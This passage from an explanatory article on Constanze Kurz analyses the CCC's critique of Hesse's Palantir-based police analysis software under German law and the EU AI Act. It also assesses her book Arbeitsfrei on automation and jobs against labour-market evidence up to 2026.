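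They also cite the journalists' figure of 15,000 uses a year, or about 60 per working day, and infer that officers use hessenDATA for everyday police work, not only in grave cases. The figure does not prove this, because some 2,000 users average only seven or eight uses each per year, and a single large investigation may need many. Only a review of why officers ran the searches could settle this, and the law does not provide for an independent evaluation.

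### Updates and AI training

The head of the police authority, or someone acting for them, may order "essential changes" (translated) to the platform. Updates can add a new kind of analysis or change how the software weighs a connection, so software that passed inspection may soon behave differently. The state's data protection commissioner must be consulted before an essential change, but only if somebody has first decided that the change is essential. Kurz and her co-authors want the police to record which version and settings they are using at any time. They also want logs of which personal data the software processed, because the law requires logs only of who used it.

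Bavaria, which uses its own version of Gotham, paid €430,000 to have the Fraunhofer Institute SIT, a public research institute for computer security, examine the program in 2023. Bavarian police reported that the institute had found no backdoors. However, the institute examined one version at one time and did not measure how often the software produced false results. Its report is not public.

The opinion also warns that training a model on police data would undermine people's rights to have data corrected or deleted, since nobody can make such a model fully "unlearn" a record. When the police delete records from the original databases, hessenDATA can drop them the next time it synchronises. A model trained on those records would still be influenced by them. Developers can train a new model without the disputed record, but doing so for every deletion would be expensive. Kurz and colleagues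 do not show that Palantir has trained a model on Hesse's police files. They infer that its staff probably do such work, and point out that the law sets no rules for it.

### High-risk duties under the AI Act

The opinion classes hessenDATA as a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act. This is probably right, but the reasoning is careless. The opinion cites number 19 of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but that list has only eight points and police work is in point 6. It also relies on the very large number of people affected, whereas the Act classifies systems by their purpose. Point 6 includes software for profiling people in the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal matters such as someone's behaviour or movements, which a program that assembles a person's contacts and whereabouts can easily do.

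Police could counter that lawmakers meant to exempt software that only displays links, an argument the opinion does not mention. The European Commission's 2021 draft listed "crime analytics", the search of large data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships, which describes Gotham almost perfectly. The final Act omits that entry. The argument fails, however, once the software profiles people. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk.

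Kurz and her co-authors overstate the AI Act's prohibitions when they include manual searches without a specific reason. Article 5 contains no such ban. Its closest provision prohibits predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime, and it exempts software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Groundless searches may well still violate the German constitution.

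High-risk status would still address several of their complaints. The provider must document the system, ensure its accuracy, and make sure that it keeps logs automatically and that people can oversee it. Under the Act, an authority can count as the provider if it puts the software into service under its own name, so the opinion has good grounds for saying that the Hesse police may be responsible. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 gives authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. The updates that worry the CCC could therefore make the duties apply sooner.

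### Automation bias

Human oversight works only if officers are willing to doubt the software. Kurz and her co-authors warn of automation bias and fear that a false link could lead directly to a police operation against the wrong person. They cite no research on police officers, but psychologists have found the effect in flight simulations, where people using an imperfect computer aid missed events that people without one noticed. The AI Act's rules on oversight also mention this risk.

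A false link is also harder to spot than a false face match. At Südkreuz, an officer could compare two photographs, but an officer who sees a link between two names has to open the underlying records to find an error such as a mistyped telephone number.

Hesse's law requires the police to prevent discriminatory algorithms. Kurz and colleagues welcome the intention but doubt that the police can carry it out, because the bias begins in the police files. If officers stop members of a minority more often, more of those people appear in the databases, and the software shows more connections to them. The constitutional judges also saw this danger, but added that automation can help prevent discrimination. Palantir's trade secrets make it difficult for outsiders to measure which effect prevails in Hesse.

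### Dependence on Palantir

The chief digital officer of the Hesse police has warned that the force would have a "large capability gap" (translated) without Palantir. The opinion treats this as an admission of dependence. Both can be true, since software that officers have used for years may be valuable and difficult to replace. Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain that ready-made platforms attract police forces because their existing computer systems have grown complicated over the years and the pressure to analyse data faster has increased.

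Moving to another supplier means transferring the links and any trained models as well as the original files, and Palantir's proprietary formats make this harder. The opinion says a European company would create similar problems. It says the law should require independent open-source software that the police can inspect and alter themselves. Ulrich Kelber, federal data protection commissioner at the time of the 2022 hearing, takes a similar position in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), where he calls for open systems under independent control and exclusively European law. But the CCC names no finished program that could replace hessenDATA, and a police force that built its own would need programmers for as long as it used the software. Hesse may soon face the difficulty of switching, because its Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software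 "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

The opinion's other demands would change the system regardless of its supplier. The police could analyse data only when they had a specific reason, and would have to report regularly on how they used the software. The opinion also calls for the state to delete AI systems it has already trained and to notify the people affected. Notifying everyone whose data went into a model could mean writing to a large part of Hesse's population, including many people who did not know they were in a police database.

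### The pending complaints and the federal bills

The opinion is part of *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, the complaint against Hesse's new law that Singelnstein (2024) drafted, dated 21 June 2024. The law was still before the court on 1 December 2026, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* GFF's complaint against Bavaria's law, filed on 23 July 2025, is also pending (GFF, 2025). GFF says the Bavarian police had used their platform for at least a year without a legal basis.

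A third complaint, from October 2022, concerned North Rhine-Westphalia. The state changed its law extensively while the case was pending, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear it. GFF notes that the police there may continue to use Gotham. The refusal does not mean that the court approved the new law, but anyone who wants a ruling on that law has to bring a new case.

Meanwhile, the federal government wants similar powers for its own police forces and for criminal investigators across the country. The Bundestag first debated its bills, which also cover searching the internet for faces, on 8 July 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026) reported. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the planned rules for criminal investigations for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. At a hearing on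 21 September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, focuses on the experts who considered the bills unconstitutional.

According to the Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte*, the CCC has joined twelve other organisations, including Amnesty International, in opposing a data analysis bill. The club signed as an organisation, and Kurz is not listed by name. The government has told the Bundestag that it has not chosen analysis software for the Federal Police or the Federal Criminal Police Office. It plans to combine separate modules, which would make it easier to replace one supplier without replacing the whole system.

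## The book "Arbeitsfrei" and the replacement of human work

*Arbeitsfrei* (Kurz and Rieger, 2013) is about machines that work as intended and take over people's jobs, whereas Kurz's arguments about surveillance concern people whom a machine wrongly suspects or needlessly records. The title means "free of work", and Germans also use the word for a day off. The first part follows bread from the field to the bakery, and the second covers driverless cars, robots and software that does mental work.

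### From the field to the loaf

Kurz and Rieger chose bread because farming, milling and baking had already gone through the kind of change they expected elsewhere. They write that 150 years ago more than half of all adults in Germany, and quite a few children, worked on farms, in mills or in bakeries. By 2013 fewer than five in 100 people worked in agriculture. The second figure leaves out mills and bakeries, but the fall is still large.

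In the early nineteenth century, a farmer with a horse and a steel plough could feed a handful of people, while a farmer today feeds hundreds. A reaper with a scythe cut perhaps half a hectare a day, and other workers then bound the sheaves and beat out the grain. A combine harvester does all of this in one pass, at several hectares an hour, often steering itself by satellite. The driver watches for blockages, and the farmer still decides what to sow and when to harvest. Some of the work has moved to the factories that build the combines, which the book also describes, but building a combine must take less labour than it saves, or farmers could not afford one.

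Wind and water took over the heavy work of milling long before computers. In a modern mill, rollers crush the grain, sieves sort it and air blows the flour through pipes between floors, so nobody carries sacks upstairs. A few millers watch the controls and test samples. Technicians service the machines, and Kurz and Rieger call these technicians "modern mill doctors" (translated), after the craftsmen who used to repair mills.

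In industrial bakeries, automatic lines knead the dough, divide it, let it rise and bake it. People load ingredients, clear faults and clean. The book also covers printing works, an oil refinery, and the warehouses and transport firms that move the goods, and reports that fewer and fewer people work in most of these places.

Kurz and Rieger worry about the quality of the remaining jobs. Many of these workers feed machines, keep to the machines' pace and do whatever a machine cannot yet do cheaply. Skilled workers become operators, and their knowledge disappears because nobody needs it any more. This is truer of the bakery line than of the technician in the mill, whose job may require more knowledge than the old miller's did.

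They expect many other occupations to change as much as farming did, only much faster. A fall from 50 to 5 per cent over 150 years is about 1.5 per cent a year. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of them retire each year, so an occupation can shrink that slowly without dismissals, as long as young people find other work. If the same fall took 20 years, the occupation would shrink by about 11 per cent a year, and retirement would cover less than a quarter of that.

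### Cars, robots and mental work

Most industrial robots before 2013 could not see, feel or navigate, so factories had to arrange everything to suit them. Kurz and Rieger argued that better sensors, faster image processing and cheaper computing power were removing this limitation, and that robots would work next to people and compete with them for jobs. One chapter describes the path from remote control to autonomy. A crane driver, for instance, may first move from the cab to an office, then supervise several cranes while software handles the routine lifts, and finally step in only when something goes wrong.

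The last chapter of the second part is about mental work. Kurz and Rieger expected many small programs, each "dumber" (translated) than a human brain but far faster, rather than a machine that thinks like a person. These programs would use the data people produce at work and at home. This described the software of 2013 well but was a poor forecast, because a single language model can now draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer's complaint.

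Their economic rule has aged better. They write that a machine replaces a worker when it costs less than a wage someone can live on, or when a company can rearrange the whole process to suit machines. The sociologist Florian Butollo gives an example of such rearrangement in *Automatisierungsdividende und gesellschaftliche Teilhabe* (2018). Banks and insurers had customers type their own details into online forms, and software then suggested a product, so the companies did not need a robot that could do everything a clerk did.

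By 2017 about 2.85 million people worked in logistics in Germany, more than three times as many as in the car industry, whereas the book describes deserted warehouses. About half of these workers had low-skilled, badly paid jobs, so Kurz and Rieger were more accurate about the quality of the work than about the number of jobs.

### Who profits from the machines

Kurz and Rieger would be glad to see machines take over monotonous and dangerous jobs. They cite a remark usually credited to the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, that machines should do any work they can so that people are free for more creative things. But they fear that the owners of the machines will keep the gains while everyone else gets lower wages or no work.

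The Luddites and the farm labourers of the Swing Riots smashed machines in early nineteenth-century England, but "Arbeitsfrei" argues that their real grievance was economic. Parliament had allowed landowners to enclose common land where poor people used to grow food, so a weaver or labourer who lost his work had no other means of support.

"Arbeitsfrei" discusses the cotton gin of 1793, a machine that combs the seeds out of cotton. An enslaved worker needed a ten-hour day to clean one pound by hand. The machine increased that output up to 25 times, and demand for the cheaper cotton grew so much that planters in the American South enslaved far more people to grow it. Kurz and Rieger conclude that the balance of power in a society determines what follows from such a boom. The example also counts against reading their book simply as an account of machines replacing workers, because this labour-saving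 machine greatly increased the demand for labour.

Germany finances pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefit largely from contributions on wages, so it has a particular problem if wages shrink as a share of the economy. On a gross monthly wage of 3,000 euros, the employer and employee together pay a little over 1,200 euros in contributions. If a machine takes over the job, the company can still sell the same goods, but these contributions stop.

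Rieger proposed a remedy in an essay in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in May 2012, before the book came out. He wanted the state to gradually shift taxes and contributions from human labour to the work of machines, so that everyone would receive a share of what he called the automation dividend. *Arbeitsfrei* is also concerned with distribution and ends with thoughts on how replacing people could be fair, but the essay appeared under Rieger's name alone, so it is not evidence of Kurz's views on tax.

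Bill Gates also supported the idea in 2017, suggesting that a company whose robot does a worker's job should pay a similar amount in tax, according to *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026), published by the financial services firm MLP. The European Parliament declined to pursue it. One difficulty is defining a robot. A combine harvester does the work of many reapers, and an online form does part of a clerk's job, but neither corresponds to a single worker whose wage a tax office could look up. The state could instead collect contributions on a company's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. This would treat people and machines alike, but it would also make investment in machines less attractive, which is a drawback for a country that expects a shortage of workers.

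### Slow growth and an ageing workforce

In *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, the economic historian Benanav (2021) argues that technology is not the reason good jobs are scarce. He agrees that the world has too few jobs, that wages have stagnated and that insecure work has spread. But if machines were replacing people quickly, output per worker would be growing fast, and its growth had been slowing.

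Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If output grows by 4 per cent and output per worker by 3 per cent, employment rises by about 1 per cent. If both grow by only 1 per cent, employment does not change, even though technology is now replacing people more slowly. According to Benanav, this is roughly what happened. Decades of overcapacity in industry weakened growth around the world, and services, where productivity rises slowly, did not make up for it.

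Benanav's argument is strong for the decades before his book but weaker as a forecast, because no one can tell from slow productivity growth in the past what the next generation of software can do. He also supported his scepticism with machines that failed to open doors or fold laundry and digital assistants that needed human help, and these examples have dated quickly. His case does not refute all of *Arbeitsfrei* either. He attacks a theory in which nearly all work is about to disappear and only a basic income can prevent disaster, whereas Kurz and Rieger pose mass unemployment as a question and spend half of the book on changes that had already happened.

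The second objection is that Germany will have too few workers. Millions of people are retiring, and Butollo (2026), in *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*, expects the supply of labour to fall faster than demand. Germany was already short of about 80,000 lorry drivers, although forecasters have long listed driving among the jobs that machines will take. He cites an international study which found that employment had grown by 6 per cent in occupations that researchers had considered at high risk of automation ten years earlier.

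Butollo attributes this to what he calls rebound effects. Companies use the labour they save to make more complicated products with longer supply chains. People have to build and maintain the automated systems, and societies need more care and education. He argues that none of this is inevitable, since people could also turn higher productivity into free time.

However, a labor shortage does not protect every worker's job. A hospital may be unable to find nurses while a car supplier in the same town lays off engineers, and Butollo himself considers retraining unrealistic in most such cases. Better software will not attract people to nursing if the pay and shifts stay the same. The sociologist Pfeiffer (2026) argues that the labor shortage reflects society's past priorities and that software cannot fix it.

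### The labour market in 2026

The strongest new evidence for *Arbeitsfrei* comes from a test of mental work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. The score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, far faster than any change in the history of farming or milling.

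A score of 41.3 per cent means that the machine can do about four in ten of the projects in the index, not that the same share of freelancers have lost their work. Clients still have to check which projects the machine got wrong, and for some projects checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. The index also covers only work that people can deliver over the internet from a finished brief. Even so, a designer who lives on such commissions now has to compete with the machine for them.

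The overall figures for the American labour market showed little of this. HRD America reported an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent for November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The bank also estimated that construction work connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so the building boom may so far have created more jobs than companies have said they cut because of AI.

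Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. They may overstate it, because managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since that sounds better than falling sales. They may also understate it, because a company that stops hiring junior staff lays nobody off. Goldman saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

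German industry has quietly replaced people before. According to research Butollo cited in 2018, robots eliminated 275,000 industrial jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, or 23 per cent of the decline in industrial employment. Companies mostly left posts empty when people retired instead of dismissing workers, and new service jobs made up for the loss. Industrial wages still fell because workers feared for their jobs.

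The number of jobs in Germany reached a record in 2024, but Butollo reports that industry has lost more than 10,000 jobs a month since the beginning of that year. Robots are unlikely to be the main cause, because that is nearly nine times the average pace at which they removed jobs in the earlier period. Weak world trade and foreign competition are more plausible explanations. Registered unemployment passed three million in August 2025 for the first time in ten years.

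Two thirds of employees already use AI at work, according to DGB's *einblick Sonderausgabe Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a publication of the German trade union federation. It also cites an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations up to June 2025, which found that writing was the most frequent use at work and that two thirds of this writing was revision of existing text. The study describes people using AI as a tool within their jobs, but it predates the models that can finish a whole project.

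Researchers writing in F.A.Z. (2026) argue that generative AI will not automatically bring mass layoffs, because companies need time and better organisation before a new technology pays off. They are probably right about the delay, but it may be shorter for an AI agent that works with ordinary office programs than for a robot that needs a rebuilt factory, because the agent needs far less preparation. Employers may also gain power over workers before jobs disappear. In *Resilienz statt Reskilling*, Teutloff and Braesemann (2025) include the balance between workers and employers among the things that generative AI changes. An employee who knows that software could do half of her job may not ask for a pay rise.

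On present evidence, *Arbeitsfrei* seems right about what machines would learn to do and who might be harmed, but premature at best about the disappearance of work as a whole.

### Kurz on what AI can do

Kurz has said less about the abilities of AI than her reputation as a critic might suggest. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) contains the transcript of a discussion she moderated at FIfF's annual conference in 2018. The panellists were Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Karen Ullrich, who was writing a doctorate on machine learning in Amsterdam.

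Kurz called AI a subject of hype and asked mostly about money and politics. She complained that a government paper on AI treated the subject as a programme for promoting business. She said it left out discrimination and people who do not know how others make decisions about them behind their backs. She also described the funding as "silly sums" (translated) compared with what American and Asian companies were spending, and pointed out that European universities increasingly depended on money from those American companies.

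Kurz's guests made the forecasts. Burchardt said that his group was trying to raise the precision of software that finds names in texts from 70 to 80 per cent, for which student assistants had to label 80,000 documents. He thought that systems trained on huge amounts of data were solving the easier problems, and hoped that Germany could compete with methods based more on explicit knowledge. His judgement is now outdated, because language models trained on huge amounts of data can find names in a text without anyone labelling documents for that task.

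Ullrich said that speech recognition already worked well enough for companies to get rid of call centres, and Goldman's mention of customer service suggests that she had identified the right sector. She was more doubtful about robots, since a robot arm could barely build a tower of blocks, and did not expect them to replace mechanics in the foreseeable future. Her view of robots is also partly out of date. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, although packing parts is still much simpler than repairing a car.

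After ChatGPT had become popular, Kurz wrote an article with Debora Weber-Wulff, a Berlin computer scientist known for her work on plagiarism. In *Maschinelles Lernen*, Weber-Wulff and Kurz (2023) vented their frustration at the endless debate about language models and offered rules for using AI systems ethically. The headline calls machine learning "not as brilliant as some hoped" (translated). As a judgment of ability, this applies to the models of 2023, none of which could have completed two in five freelance projects to a professional standard.

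Kurz has a stronger case on reliability. A system that does brilliant work one day can make up a source the next, and in the 2026 opinion on Hesse's police software she and her co-authors considered language models too unreliable for police analysis. Unlike a freelancer's client who receives a bad draft, a person wrongly suspected by the police can't simply reject the result. A search found no statements by Kurz on AI and jobs from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether she would still defend the forecasts in *Arbeitsfrei* or how she would change them.
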